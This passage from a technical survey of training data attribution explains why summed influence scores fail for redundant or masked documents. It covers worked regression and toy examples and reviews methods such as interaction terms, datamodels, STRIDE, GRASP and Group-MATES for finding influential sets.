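The pages that repeat a fact are redundant. Each makes up for the loss of the other, so removing both does more damage than the sum of their individual effects. Removing both links of the chain does less damage than the sum, because the links are complementary and each is useful because the other is there. Rankings can also miss documents that are masked, meaning that their effect stays hidden until certain other documents are removed too. Both pages about the opening year would rank low by leave-one-out effect, although together they are all the evidence for the answer.

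If even one similar record stays in the training data, it can hide most of the effect of deleting a record. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses synthetic numerical records, some in families of similar records and some isolated. The median loss after retraining, as a fraction of the original test error, was 0.326 when the deleted record was the only member of its family, 0.041 when one other member remained, and 0.020 when fifteen remained. The first remaining member therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop. Larger families also made the datasets larger, but losses stayed higher throughout for isolated records, which suggests that the similar records caused the drop.

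Redundancy is harder to isolate in real text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that removing every document annotated as support for any of 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 9 points. Other documents may have supplied the same facts. But removing the documents picked by BM25, a keyword-search formula, lowered accuracy by 15 points, although they included only 76 percent of the annotated ones. Some unannotated documents must therefore have contributed substantially. According to the paper, the highest-ranked documents include ones that teach the general pattern of an answer, so the 9-point drop does not by itself show that other documents supplied the same facts.

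### What adding the scores takes for granted

For a set of documents $S$, the additive prediction is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \sum_{z\in S}\bigl[\,f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)\,\bigr]$$

In practice, an influence score replaces each term on the right. These scores have errors, but if they were all exact, the prediction would follow from two further assumptions. The first is that parameter shifts add, so removing the whole set moves the parameters by the sum of the shifts from removing each example alone. The second is that the loss on the target changes in proportion to the parameter shift, so doubling the shift doubles the change in loss.

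Both assumptions fail in the toy corpus of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, where the model is a single guess and the query is the number 2. The trained guess is 3, with a loss of 0.5. Removing the 1 raises the guess by 0.67, and removing the 2 raises it by 0.33. Removing both raises it by 1.50, more than the sum of 1.00, because each removal has a larger effect when fewer numbers remain. The loss also grows with the square of the distance from the query, so the larger shift increases it disproportionately. The single removals raise the loss by 0.89 and 0.39, or 1.28 in total, while the joint removal raises it by 2.63.

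Individual scores can fail to add up when the set is a few hundred documents out of many millions, as well as when it is half the corpus. The set's share of the corpus matters, but so does whether the remaining documents can teach the model the same thing. The two pages about the bridge are a tiny share of the corpus, but they are its only evidence about the opening year.

### An exact answer for one-variable regression

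Linear regression with one variable isolates the failure of parameter shifts to add. The model predicts $y$ as a slope times $x$, with no constant term, and the fitted slope is $\hat\beta = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for how far the slope falls when one removes a set $S$ and refits:

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} \;=\; \frac{\sum_{s\in S} x_s r_s}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}, \qquad r_s = y_s - \hat\beta x_s$$

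The formula comes from the equation that defines the slope, $\sum x_i y_i = \hat\beta \sum x_i^2$. Subtracting the removed points' $x_i y_i$ terms from both sides and dividing by the remaining sum of squares gives the formula exactly.

The numerator adds up how strongly each removed point pulled the slope upwards, and the denominator measures how firmly the remaining points fix the slope. Both are sums over points, but their ratio is not the sum of the points' individual effects, because removing each point also shrinks the denominator for the others.

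Take four points with $x = (1, 2, 2, 1)$ and $y = (5, 1.25, 1.25, -10)$. The fitted slope is zero, so each residual $r$ equals $y$. The aim is to find the two points whose removal lowers the slope most.

| Point | $x$ | $y$ | Pull, $xr$ | Hold, $x^2$ | Fall in slope if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.42 |
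| 4 | 1 | −10 | −10 | 1 | −1.11 |

Removing point 4 changes the slope the most, but raises it. Among the points whose removal lowers the slope, point 1 has the largest effect. The next table compares the three pairs that don't include point 4. The influence function leaves the denominator at its full value of 10, so its estimate for a pair is the pair's total pull divided by 10.

| Points removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of exact single effects | Exact joint effect |
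|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.50 |

The best pair to remove is points 2 and 3, although both sums rank it last of the three pairs. These points pull only weakly on the slope, but they contribute 8 of the 10 units in $\sum x^2$, which determines how strongly the data resist a change in slope. Removing them leaves only points 1 and 4, both at $x = 1$, so the slope drops to −2.5, the average of 5 and −10.

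Greedy search fails here. It removes the point with the largest effect, recomputes the effects of the others, and repeats. Because it starts with point 1 and never puts a point back, it can reach only 1.50. Recomputing helps a little, since the gain from removing point 3 rises from 0.42 at the start to 0.94 once point 1 is gone. But the gain is 2.08 if point 2 is removed first instead, and greedy search misses this because it always starts with the best single point.

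This example shows a joint effect larger than the sum and a failure of greedy selection, but it does not meet Konrad and Kuschnig's strict definition of masking. They call a point masked if it belongs to the best set of size $k$ even though at least $k$ points outside the set have larger single effects. Masking appears if we add a second copy of point 1 and change the last point's $y$ from −10 to −15, which keeps the fitted slope at zero. The two copies of point 1 then have single effects of 0.50 each, and points 2 and 3 have 0.36 each. Removing the two copies lowers the slope by 1.11, while removing points 2 and 3 lowers it by 1.67. Points 2 and 3 are therefore the best pair, but a ranking by single effects would leave both out.

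Trying every set is rarely practical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. Their formula gives a shortcut for finding the best set exactly, so they could measure how often greedy search goes wrong on real data. In seven randomised trials of microcredit, greedy search often came close to the largest possible effect but chose different observations. In a trial from Mongolia, however, it made an early choice it couldn't reverse and stayed far below the largest possible effect.

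The exact result does not carry over to language models. It depends on a squared-error loss, for which each point adds a fixed amount to the denominator, and on a single slope, which makes the denominator a single number. In a language model, the denominator becomes a Hessian over billions of parameters that changes as the parameters move, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. But the mechanism applies more generally, because deleting a document removes both its push on the parameters and its contribution to holding them in place.

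### Why summed scores looked good enough

Summed influence nevertheless did surprisingly well in its first large test. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) deliberately built groups of training examples for which the approximation should have failed. They trained logistic regression on five datasets and formed 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples. Most groups consisted of similar examples, and some consisted of examples that all had high or all had low influence on a test example. The researchers then retrained the model without each group.

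The summed scores were often far off in size, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 for predicted and actual effects. The method also worked on groups that nobody had constructed for the experiment. In a dataset of crowdsourced sentence pairs, the correlation for removing all the examples one worker had written was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

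The sum was usually smaller than the actual effect. Koh and colleagues split the error into two parts, one for each of the assumptions above. Most of the error disappeared when they recomputed the Hessian without the removed group, a correction known as the Newton approximation. For identical copies of one example, they proved that this correction divides the summed influence by one minus the copies' share of the training loss's curvature in the direction that removing them moves the parameters.

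The regression example follows the same rule exactly. Points 2 and 3 are identical and provide 80 percent of the hold, so their summed score of 0.50 is divided by the remaining 0.2, which gives a true effect of 2.50. Points 1 and 2 provide 50 percent, so their summed score of 0.75 is divided by 0.5, which gives 1.50. Summed scores rank groups correctly when these divisors are similar, but can rank them wrongly when the divisors differ. Koh and colleagues used this to construct synthetic groups for which the ranking by summed scores did not match the ranking by true effect. In another synthetic case, the influence estimate and the more accurate Newton approximation had opposite signs for some groups. The researchers could not fully explain why summed scores worked so much better on real datasets than the theory guaranteed, and they left open whether the same would be true of neural networks.

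A year later, *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) extended the influence function to second order in the group's weight to improve the estimate of the parameter shift. The added term compares the average Hessian of the group with that of the whole training set, and it grows with the fraction of the data removed. With logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by at least 15 percent for groups drawn from one class. For random groups, it made little difference until the groups were large.

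Basu and colleagues also tested the ordinary influence function and their correction on a small neural network with two hidden layers. Neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. So by 2020 summed scores had worked well on linear models, but this result suggested that they might not work as well on other models.

### The interaction term

Heo and colleagues address the other assumption, that the target responds in proportion to the parameter shift. Write $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$, so that removing document $i$ shifts the parameters by about $u_i/N$. They keep this additive estimate of the shift, but follow the target one order further. For a small shift $\delta$, the target changes by roughly $\nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H_f\,\delta$, where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the target instead of the training loss. Here $\delta$ is the sum of the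 shifts $u_i/N$ over the set, so multiplying out gives a term for every pair of documents. With $I_i$ for the ordinary influence score of document $i$, the estimate becomes

$$f(\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \sum_{i\in S} I_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\Bigl[\,\sum_{i\in S}\kappa(i,i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\kappa(i,j)\Bigr], \qquad \kappa(i,j) = u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j$$

The first part is the sum of influence scores, and the second comes from the curvature of the target. In the second part, the terms $\kappa(i,i)$ correct the scores of individual documents, while the terms $\kappa(i,j)$ apply to pairs of documents and are missing from any list of individual scores.

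The sign of $\kappa(i,j)$ is easiest to interpret where the target curves upwards in every direction. There, it is positive if the two documents shift the parameters in ways that affect the target similarly, and negative if the shifts work against each other. A positive value means that removing both documents leaves the loss higher than the sum of the two single estimates predicts. If both documents help the task, removing the pair therefore does more harm than their scores predict. If both harm it, removing the pair helps less than predicted.

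Adding documents to the training data reverses the parameter shift, which flips the sign of the first part of the estimate. The second part keeps its sign because the shift appears in it twice. If two identical helpful documents each have an influence of 0.10, and the correction to each single score is 0.02, the interaction between them is 0.04.

| Action | One document | Sum for two | Two together |
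|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.28 |
| Add another copy | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.12 |

The same positive interaction means that removing both documents does more damage than the sum of their individual effects, while adding both helps less than the sum. By this estimate, adding a third such document wouldn't lower the loss at all. Scores that suit an evidence set can therefore be misleading when used to choose new data. With a negative interaction, removing both documents does less damage than the sum, and adding both helps more.

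Heo and colleagues prove that in binary logistic regression, two examples with similar inputs are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels, because together they then show where the boundary between the classes runs. They also extend the result to deep classifiers under further conditions. In neural networks, the target can also curve downwards in some directions, and the signs reverse in those directions.

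They compared the estimate with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. These were logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, small networks on images of clothing and on two numerical prediction tasks, and a larger image network, ResNet-9, on photographs. For each combination they formed 50 groups, of 400 examples in all but one case, by choosing a random example and adding the ones on which the model's output was most similar. They chose such groups because earlier work had found that group estimates are inaccurate for them. The target was the average loss on held-out test data, which is a whole-task target.

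Summed influence ranked the groups well on the digits, but on the harder combinations it had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. Summed scores from TRAK and TracIn did about as well as ordinary influence. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to the interaction term either changed the ranking little or made it substantially worse. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the neural networks' many minima, because the trained parameters may not change smoothly as the group's weight changes, which makes a second-order estimate of the shift unstable.

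In the toy corpus, where everything is stable, the two corrections fit together. When the numbers 1 and 2 are both missing, the estimates are as follows.

| Method | Shift in the guess | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| With the interaction term of Heo and colleagues | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| With the shift of Basu and colleagues | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Actual retraining | 1.50 | 2.63 |

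The interaction term corrects only how the target responds to the estimated shift, so any error in the shift itself remains. In the regression example the term would be exactly zero, because the target is the slope, which is the parameter itself and so has no curvature. The estimate for points 2 and 3 would stay at 0.50 instead of 2.50. Something similar could happen with the two pages about the bridge. If a model has learned the year well from both pages, its gradient on the sentences that state the year may be near zero. The estimated shifts and any interaction calculated from them would then be tiny.

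Interactions can also involve more than two examples. If three pages state the opening year, deleting any one or two of them may change almost nothing, while deleting all three removes the fact. Measuring the effect of deleting each page and each pair would not reveal this. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits models that predict performance from the combination of data groups used in training. In one experiment, the task was to identify sets of three groups that act together. With 160 new observations, a model built for high-order interactions reached an average precision (where 1 is perfect) of 0.78 and 0.75 on two random seeds, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for a regression with three-way terms. With only 48 or 64 observations, the regression did better on average, so finding such interactions takes many observations.

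The same paper used ten kinds of model to predict the effect of removing either one of 24 groups or every group that supplied a relation the task required. The interaction model had the lowest error for joint removals when it had 1,024 observations, but a different kind of model had the lowest error for single removals. So a model's accuracy on single removals is a poor guide to its accuracy on joint removals.

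### When the right order is enough

Rank agreement is enough when someone only has to choose among groups defined in advance. A developer with twenty data sources and the budget to retrain without three of them needs to know which three look most important, and the exact sizes of their effects matter little. Summed scores are most reliable for this when the groups are similarly redundant, because the sum then understates all their effects by about the same factor. If one source consists of unique reference articles and another of news stories that a hundred sites reprinted, the sum could rank them in the wrong order.

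A rank correlation alone can't support a claim about size, such as that a thousand documents account for half of a model's ability at arithmetic. Heo and colleagues report only rank correlations for their six comparisons, so their results don't establish that the interaction term gives accurate sizes.

Finding an evidence set is also harder than ranking given groups, because it requires getting the top of the ranking right. A rank correlation averages over all the groups, so one mistake at the top barely changes it. If the most important of 1,000 groups came 500th in the predicted ranking and all the others were in the correct order, the Spearman correlation would still be above 0.998. In the regression example, summed influence has a correlation of 0.82 with the exact effects of the six possible pairs, yet it ranks the best pair third.

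Koh and colleagues tested groups with extreme scores, so their results are somewhat reassuring about sets that a search assembles from the top of a ranking, but less so about masked documents, which would never enter such a set because their individual scores are low.

Scoring groups of examples instead of single ones can reduce the problem. Matlin and colleagues recommend scoring data in the same units in which a developer will change it, but warn that broad categories can conceal opposing effects. If a developer gathers all the pages that state the same fact and retrains without them, redundancy among those pages can no longer hide their effect. The clustering has to be thorough, because in the experiment with families of synthetic records, leaving in a single related record cut the loss to an eighth.

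## How methods search a corpus for an influential set

Scoring related pages together works only once someone knows which pages are related. A search for an evidence set has to discover the group as well as estimate its effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, write this search as an optimisation problem. With the average test loss $F$ as the target, it is

$$S_k^{*} = \arg\max_{|S|\le k}\;\bigl[\,F(\hat\theta_{-S}) - F(\hat\theta)\,\bigr]$$

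The goal is to find the set of at most $k$ documents whose removal raises the loss on the task the most. A corpus of a million documents contains about $10^{442}$ sets of 100, and measuring the effect of each one takes a training run. Hu and colleagues note that a close variant of the problem is NP-hard even in linear regression, so no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time. Researchers therefore use approximate searches. They rank documents individually, pick them one at a time, fit a predictor to many training runs, or score whole sets with a formula that penalises overlap.

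### Taking the top of the ranking

The simplest search scores every document for its influence on the whole task, ranks the documents by score and keeps the top $k$. The same ranking works for every $k$. The result is the best set of $k$ documents if each score is accurate and the documents' combined effect is the sum of their individual effects.

The scores can be wrong even in linear regression, where the exact effect of removing one point is its influence divided by $1-h$. Here $h$ is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on the point itself. The influence function leaves out this division, so it underestimates the effect of removing high-leverage points the most. Hu and colleagues construct datasets in which the point with the highest influence score is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most.

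Dividing by $1-h$ makes the single effects exact, but ranking by them can still miss the best set. One cause is amplification, in which removing a set of similar points has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' single effects. Removing all $c$ identical copies of a point has $\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$ times the effect of removing one. This factor is 6 for points 2 and 3 in the earlier regression example, and it grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1, so a document with a low rank can still belong to the best set.

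The other cause is cancellation, in which removing a second document undoes the effect of removing the first. It happens in the toy corpus of 1, 2, 3 and 6 if the query is 3, because the trained guess is right and the loss is zero before any document is removed.

| Removed | New guess | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 and 1 | 2.50 | 0.13 |
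| 6 and 3 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

Ranking points by their single effects picks the 6 and the 1. But removing the 6 lowers the guess and removing the 1 raises it, so removing both increases the loss less than removing the 6 alone. The best point to remove with the 6 is the 3, which has no effect by itself, and removing any other pair doesn't raise the loss more. Cancellation doesn't depend on the loss being curved, because it also occurs in the examples that Hu and colleagues give, where the target is a prediction instead of a loss.

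Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* that, on real pretraining data, individual influences diverge from group influences after about a hundred documents, which is less than one training batch. Individual scores are therefore a good guide only for small sets.

### Choosing one document at a time

Greedy search can deal with cancellation because it refits the model and rescores the remaining documents after each removal. In the toy corpus it removes the 6 first, which leaves 1, 2 and 3 and a guess of 2. Removing the 1 would now move the guess back towards the query, while removing the 3 would move it further away, so the search removes the 3 and finds a best pair.

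Hu and colleagues prove that, in their linear regression setting, rescoring corrects for cancellation for pairs of points if the most influential point belongs to the best pair. If it doesn't, greedy search fails, as it did in the regression example.

They also compared greedy search with and without rescoring on real data, using linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on a table of waveform measurements, and a small neural network on handwritten digits. Rescoring found sets with larger average effects at every size they tried. For the neural network, they had to average over five trained models and approximate some of the retraining. The comparison does not show how close the sets found by rescoring came to the best possible ones.

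Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible value if adding a document never lowers a set's value and if each document adds less the more the set already contains. The second property is called submodularity. Removing redundant documents follows the opposite pattern, as in the bridge example, where deleting the second page did far more damage than deleting the first. Hu and colleagues show that even a second-order approximation of the removal effect is generally not submodular, and they infer that the true effect probably isn't either.

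Each redundant document added, by contrast, helps less than the last. Greedy search is therefore better suited to building up a training set than to finding redundant evidence in an existing one.

Heo and colleagues use it in this more favourable direction, and they avoid refitting the model after each choice by using their interaction term to update the scores. If $S$ is the set chosen so far, they estimate that adding document $i$ changes the target by

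$$m(i\mid S) \;=\; -I_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j\in S}\kappa(i,j) \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\,\kappa(i,i)$$

The first term favours documents that help on their own, and the sum penalises those that overlap with earlier choices. At each step the search adds the document with the lowest value. In the earlier example of two identical helpful documents, the first lowers the loss by 0.08 and its copy lowers it by only another 0.04. After choosing the first, the search would choose an unrelated document that lowers the loss by 0.05 over the copy. The parameter shifts used to compute these scores all come from one trained model and stay fixed during the search, so rescoring doesn't correct any errors in them.

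The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and a pool of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples. For each of seven tasks, the researchers selected 5 percent of the pool, fine-tuned the model on the selection, and measured its test performance over five random seeds. The table shows a word-overlap score for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Random | Top influence scores | Greedy with interactions |
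|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The greedy method beat random selection on all seven tasks and was the best of six methods on five. On GSM8K, two methods that pick examples resembling the test scored about 58. Selecting the examples with the top influence scores did worse than random selection on six tasks, though the differences on PIQA and ECQA are small enough to be noise. The two influence methods differ only in the interaction term, so the gap between them, nearly 10 points on average, is good evidence that overlap was the problem. The overlap was visible in a smaller experiment on handwritten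 digits, where small selections from the top of the influence ranking consisted mostly of a few digits, while the greedy selections were as varied as random ones.

### Fitting a predictor to many training runs

Influence scores describe small changes around one finished model. Datamodels, introduced by Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, use the results of many training runs instead. A researcher trains models on many different subsets of the corpus, records the loss on the query for each, and fits a function that predicts the loss from the subset. In the simplest version the function is a sum with one weight per document:

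$$y_k \;\approx\; \sum_i M_{ki}\,w_i$$

Here $y_k$ is the rise in the loss when run $k$ leaves out certain documents, $M_{ki}$ is 1 if document $i$ is one of them and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the document's estimated effect. Researchers can evaluate the trained models on any test set, so targeting a whole task requires no extra training runs.

Although the fitted function is additive, it can detect redundant documents that single removals miss. Suppose each run includes each of the two pages about the bridge with a probability of one half. Leaving out one page raises the loss by 0.1 if the other is present and by 1.9 if it isn't, so its average effect is 1.0. The two weights add up to 2.0, which is the true effect of removing the pair. But this stops working when there are many copies. If ten pages state the year and any one of them is enough to learn it, the loss rises only in runs that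 omit all ten, about one in 1,024. The ten weights then add up to about 0.04, although removing all ten pages would raise the loss by 2.0.

A corpus also has far more documents than the number of training runs anyone could do, so many sets of weights fit the results equally well. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) choose among them by assuming that only a few documents matter for any one prediction. They look for weights that fit the measurements while keeping the sum of the weights' absolute values small, which sets most weights to zero. In theory, if $s$ of $n$ documents matter, finding them takes a number of measurements proportional to $s\log(n/s)$. In their largest setting, with 11.4 million training examples, $s\log(n/s)$ is 617 if 50 examples matter, and they use 1,000 subsets.

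This assumption is harder to defend for a whole task than for one answer. If a model's ability at arithmetic depends on 10,000 of the 11.4 million examples, the same expression comes to about 70,000. A search with 1,000 measurements could still return a short list of documents, but the list might be short only because the method is biased toward short lists.

STRIDE, the method of Dagli and colleagues, also replaces the training runs with simulations. It freezes one trained model and learns a small correction to the model's output for each subset of the data. The correction compresses the activations at one layer into a few numbers and converts these into changes in the scores of the possible next tokens. The objective for learning the corrections has three parts:

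- The corrected model should predict the documents in the subset better.
- Its predictions on other documents should stay close to the original ones.
- The effects of the corrections on the loss should be as close to additive as possible.

To trace an answer, the researchers apply every correction in turn, record how much each changes the loss, and solve for the documents' weights.

STRIDE's scores were compared with the results of actual retraining on 256 subsets, using 500 test examples and models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Its average LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18. The strongest competitor, AirRep, reached 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow to run on the largest. STRIDE's lead is small compared with the reported spread of 0.07 to 0.13 in its LDS, and even the best of these correlations is weak.

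The simulations also measure something different from removal. Dagli and colleagues describe the corrections as grounded in the effects of retraining, but the objective uses only each subset's text, not retrained models. A correction therefore shows what the model gains from extra emphasis on a subset, and for redundant documents this can be much less than what it would lose without them. The LDS doesn't fully test for this problem. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high LDS always reflects better attribution or sometimes just a closer match to the measure's additive form, and STRIDE rewards additivity directly. Its LDS is still real evidence about random subsets, because the outcomes came from retrained models, but not necessarily about evidence sets, which aren't random.

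Once a method has fitted an additive predictor, it can again find the best set by taking the examples with the top scores. DsDm, a method by Engstrom and colleagues for selecting pretraining data with datamodels, does this. According to Yu and colleagues, it treats each training example's contribution as independent and keeps the $n$ best examples. It can therefore choose several documents that help in the same way.

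### Scoring a whole set with a penalty for overlap

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, give each candidate set a single score that takes overlap into account. They start with an upper limit on the loss after a change in the parameters. Assume that the target is $\beta$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. For any shift $\delta$, with $g$ the gradient of the target, it follows that

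$$F(\theta+\delta) \;\le\; F(\theta) + g^{\top}\delta + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Let $u_i$ again be the parameter shift associated with document $i$, and suppose that training on a set $T$ moves the parameters by $\delta = -\eta\sum_{i\in T}u_i$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Substituting this and rearranging gives a lower limit on the improvement:

$$F(\theta)-F(\theta+\delta) \;\ge\; \eta\sum_{i\in T} g^{\top}u_i \;-\; \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,\Bigl\lVert\sum_{i\in T}u_i\Bigr\rVert^2$$

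The first term is the familiar sum of influence scores. The second is a penalty, and multiplying out the squared length shows where it comes from:

$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_{i\in T}u_i\Bigr\rVert^2 = \sum_{i\in T}\lVert u_i\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}u_i^{\top}u_j$$

When two documents shift the parameters in similar directions, their product $u_i^{\top}u_j$ is positive and increases the penalty. A second copy of a document therefore adds less to the score than the first.

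The bound is much like the estimate of Heo and colleagues, but they use the target's actual curvature in each direction, while the bound uses the same $\beta$ in every direction. Two documents whose overlap is unrelated to the task therefore get the same penalty as two whose overlap is relevant to it. The bound also gives only a minimum improvement, and the set with the highest minimum need not improve the model most.

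Min and colleagues take only the form of the score from the bound, because they can't compute $\beta$ for a real model. Storing a full $u_i$ for every document would also take too much memory, so they summarise each document by two short vectors from the model's last layer, one for the hidden state and one for the difference between the predicted and actual tokens. They then calibrate the weights of the relevance and overlap terms on development tasks. These weights depend somewhat on the task. When they calibrated on SciQ, a science test, the score's rank correlation with actual results on a logical reasoning test was 0.30, compared with 0.47 when they calibrated on the reasoning test itself.

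For the main test, they trained models with 50 million parameters on subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text, then compared each method's predicted ranking of the subsets with their actual ranking on five benchmarks. The mean rank correlation was 0.361 for GRASP, 0.174 for TracIn, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25. GRASP had the highest correlation on every benchmark. To check for random variation, they retrained on 30 SciQ subsets with three seeds each, and GRASP still led, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.24 for TRAK.

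The method's own developers obtained this result with a very small model, and other groups can't repeat it exactly because the corpus is private. The developers' report of which parts of the score accounted for the result is still informative.

| Version of the score | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the test only | 0.086 |
| Relevance and the size of each document's own shift | 0.187 |
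| Overlap between pairs only | 0.246 |
| Full score | 0.360 |

Relevance alone did worse than TracIn. The overlap between pairs of training documents did better than TracIn, although it doesn't depend on the test questions. So GRASP seems partly to predict how good a subset is in general, whereas an evidence set should be specific to its task. The full score did clearly better than either part, which suggests that relevance and overlap complement each other.

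It is less certain that the score benefits from identifying which documents overlap. When Min and colleagues shuffled the overlap values among the pairs, the correlation was 0.237. They compare this with the full score and conclude that the correct pairing matters, but they don't specify whether the shuffled version still included relevance. If it didn't, the result should be compared with 0.246, and the correct pairing added almost nothing.

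The advantage over relevance scores also depends on how much of the corpus is missing. The next table gives results for SciQ.

| Share of the data removed | Relevance only | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

An evidence set would usually be much less than 1 percent of a corpus, and GRASP has no advantage at that size. Min and colleagues say this is because the effects of such small changes are close to additive. That is plausible for a sampled 1 percent, which would rarely contain every copy of a fact. But additivity wouldn't hold for a set that a search assembled from documents on the same subject, and this experiment doesn't test such sets.

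GRASP also only scores the sets it is given, so a search needs another way to generate candidates, such as adding or swapping one document at a time. A search that tries millions of candidates and keeps the one with the highest predicted effect will tend to keep one whose effect the score overestimates. The winning score is then less accurate than the correlation over ordinary subsets suggests.

Group-MATES, the method of Yu and colleagues, learns how documents interact from measurements instead of deriving a penalty. The researchers take the current model, train it briefly on one document and then on another, and record how much the loss on a set of reference tasks falls. They repeat this for many pairs and train a second, smaller model to predict the results. Its prediction for a pair is

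$$a_1 + \Bigl[1-\alpha\Bigl(\frac{\text{sim}}{\beta'}-1\Bigr)-1\Bigr]a_2 \;=\; a_1 - \alpha\Bigl(\frac{\text{sim}}{\beta'}-1\Bigr)a_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the documents' individual influences, $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of their representations, and $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are learned numbers that both start at 1. At those starting values, a second document adds its full influence if it is unrelated to the first and nothing if the two are identical. The search then builds up a training set greedily within clusters of similar documents, which saves time but ignores interactions between clusters.

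On DCLM, a benchmark for selecting pretraining data, a model with 412 million parameters scored 10 percent higher in relative terms on 22 tasks when trained on the selected data than when trained on random data. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the gain was 4 percent. MATES, an earlier version that scores documents individually, is a fairer baseline, and the gains over it were 6 and 1 percent. Accounting for interactions between documents seems to help, but these two results don't establish that the benefit persists at larger scales. The method also measures interactions only between pairs of documents and over very short training, so it can't detect a fact that the model would lose only if many pages were missing.

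### Explaining a finished model and choosing data for the next one

An evidence set explains a finished model's performance by identifying the documents without which it would have done worse. A developer choosing data for the next model wants the documents that would make it as good as possible. The same algorithm can find either set, but Hu and colleagues warn against confusing the two. The difference matters when documents repeat the same information. If ten pages state a fact, an evidence set for that fact must contain all ten, because the model would still learn the fact from any page left in the corpus. A good training set needs only one or two of them. A penalty for overlap therefore helps when building a training set, but can make a search for evidence stop too early.

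*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) tested the same scores for both purposes on a small image classifier. One score, information loss, measures how much more uncertain the model would be about a test image without a given set of training images. Another, information gain, measures how much its uncertainty would fall if it trained on that set alone. Information loss is not submodular, but information gain is, so the guarantee for greedy search applies to information gain.

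To test how well each method explains a model's mistakes, they planted training images with a small pattern in one corner and a wrong label, so that the trained model gave the wrong label whenever it saw the pattern. The known cause of each such mistake was the 50 planted images of the relevant class. The top 50 images by information loss included all 50 planted images. Information gain found 97 percent of them, influence functions with EK-FAC found 6 percent, and TRAK found 1 percent.

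To test how well each score selects training data, they trained new models on only the images it selected for a group of 500 test images. With 500 training images, accuracy was 35 percent for information gain, 31 percent for random selection, 23 percent for EK-FAC and 16 percent for TRAK. Information loss, which had found every planted image, also did much worse than information gain in this test.

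TRAK's scores can still be informative about the trained model, despite its poor result at selection. In a third experiment, Tailor and colleagues removed the training images that each method ranked highest for a test image, retrained the model, and checked whether it misclassified that image. TRAK did nearly as well as their own scores on the same image dataset. The two experiments differed in design as well as purpose. The removal test used one test image at a time and considered only training images with the same label, while the selection test averaged scores over 500 images. Much of the poor performance in the selection test came from choosing too many images of some classes. Choosing equal numbers from each class improved the influence methods substantially, but they still did worse than information gain.

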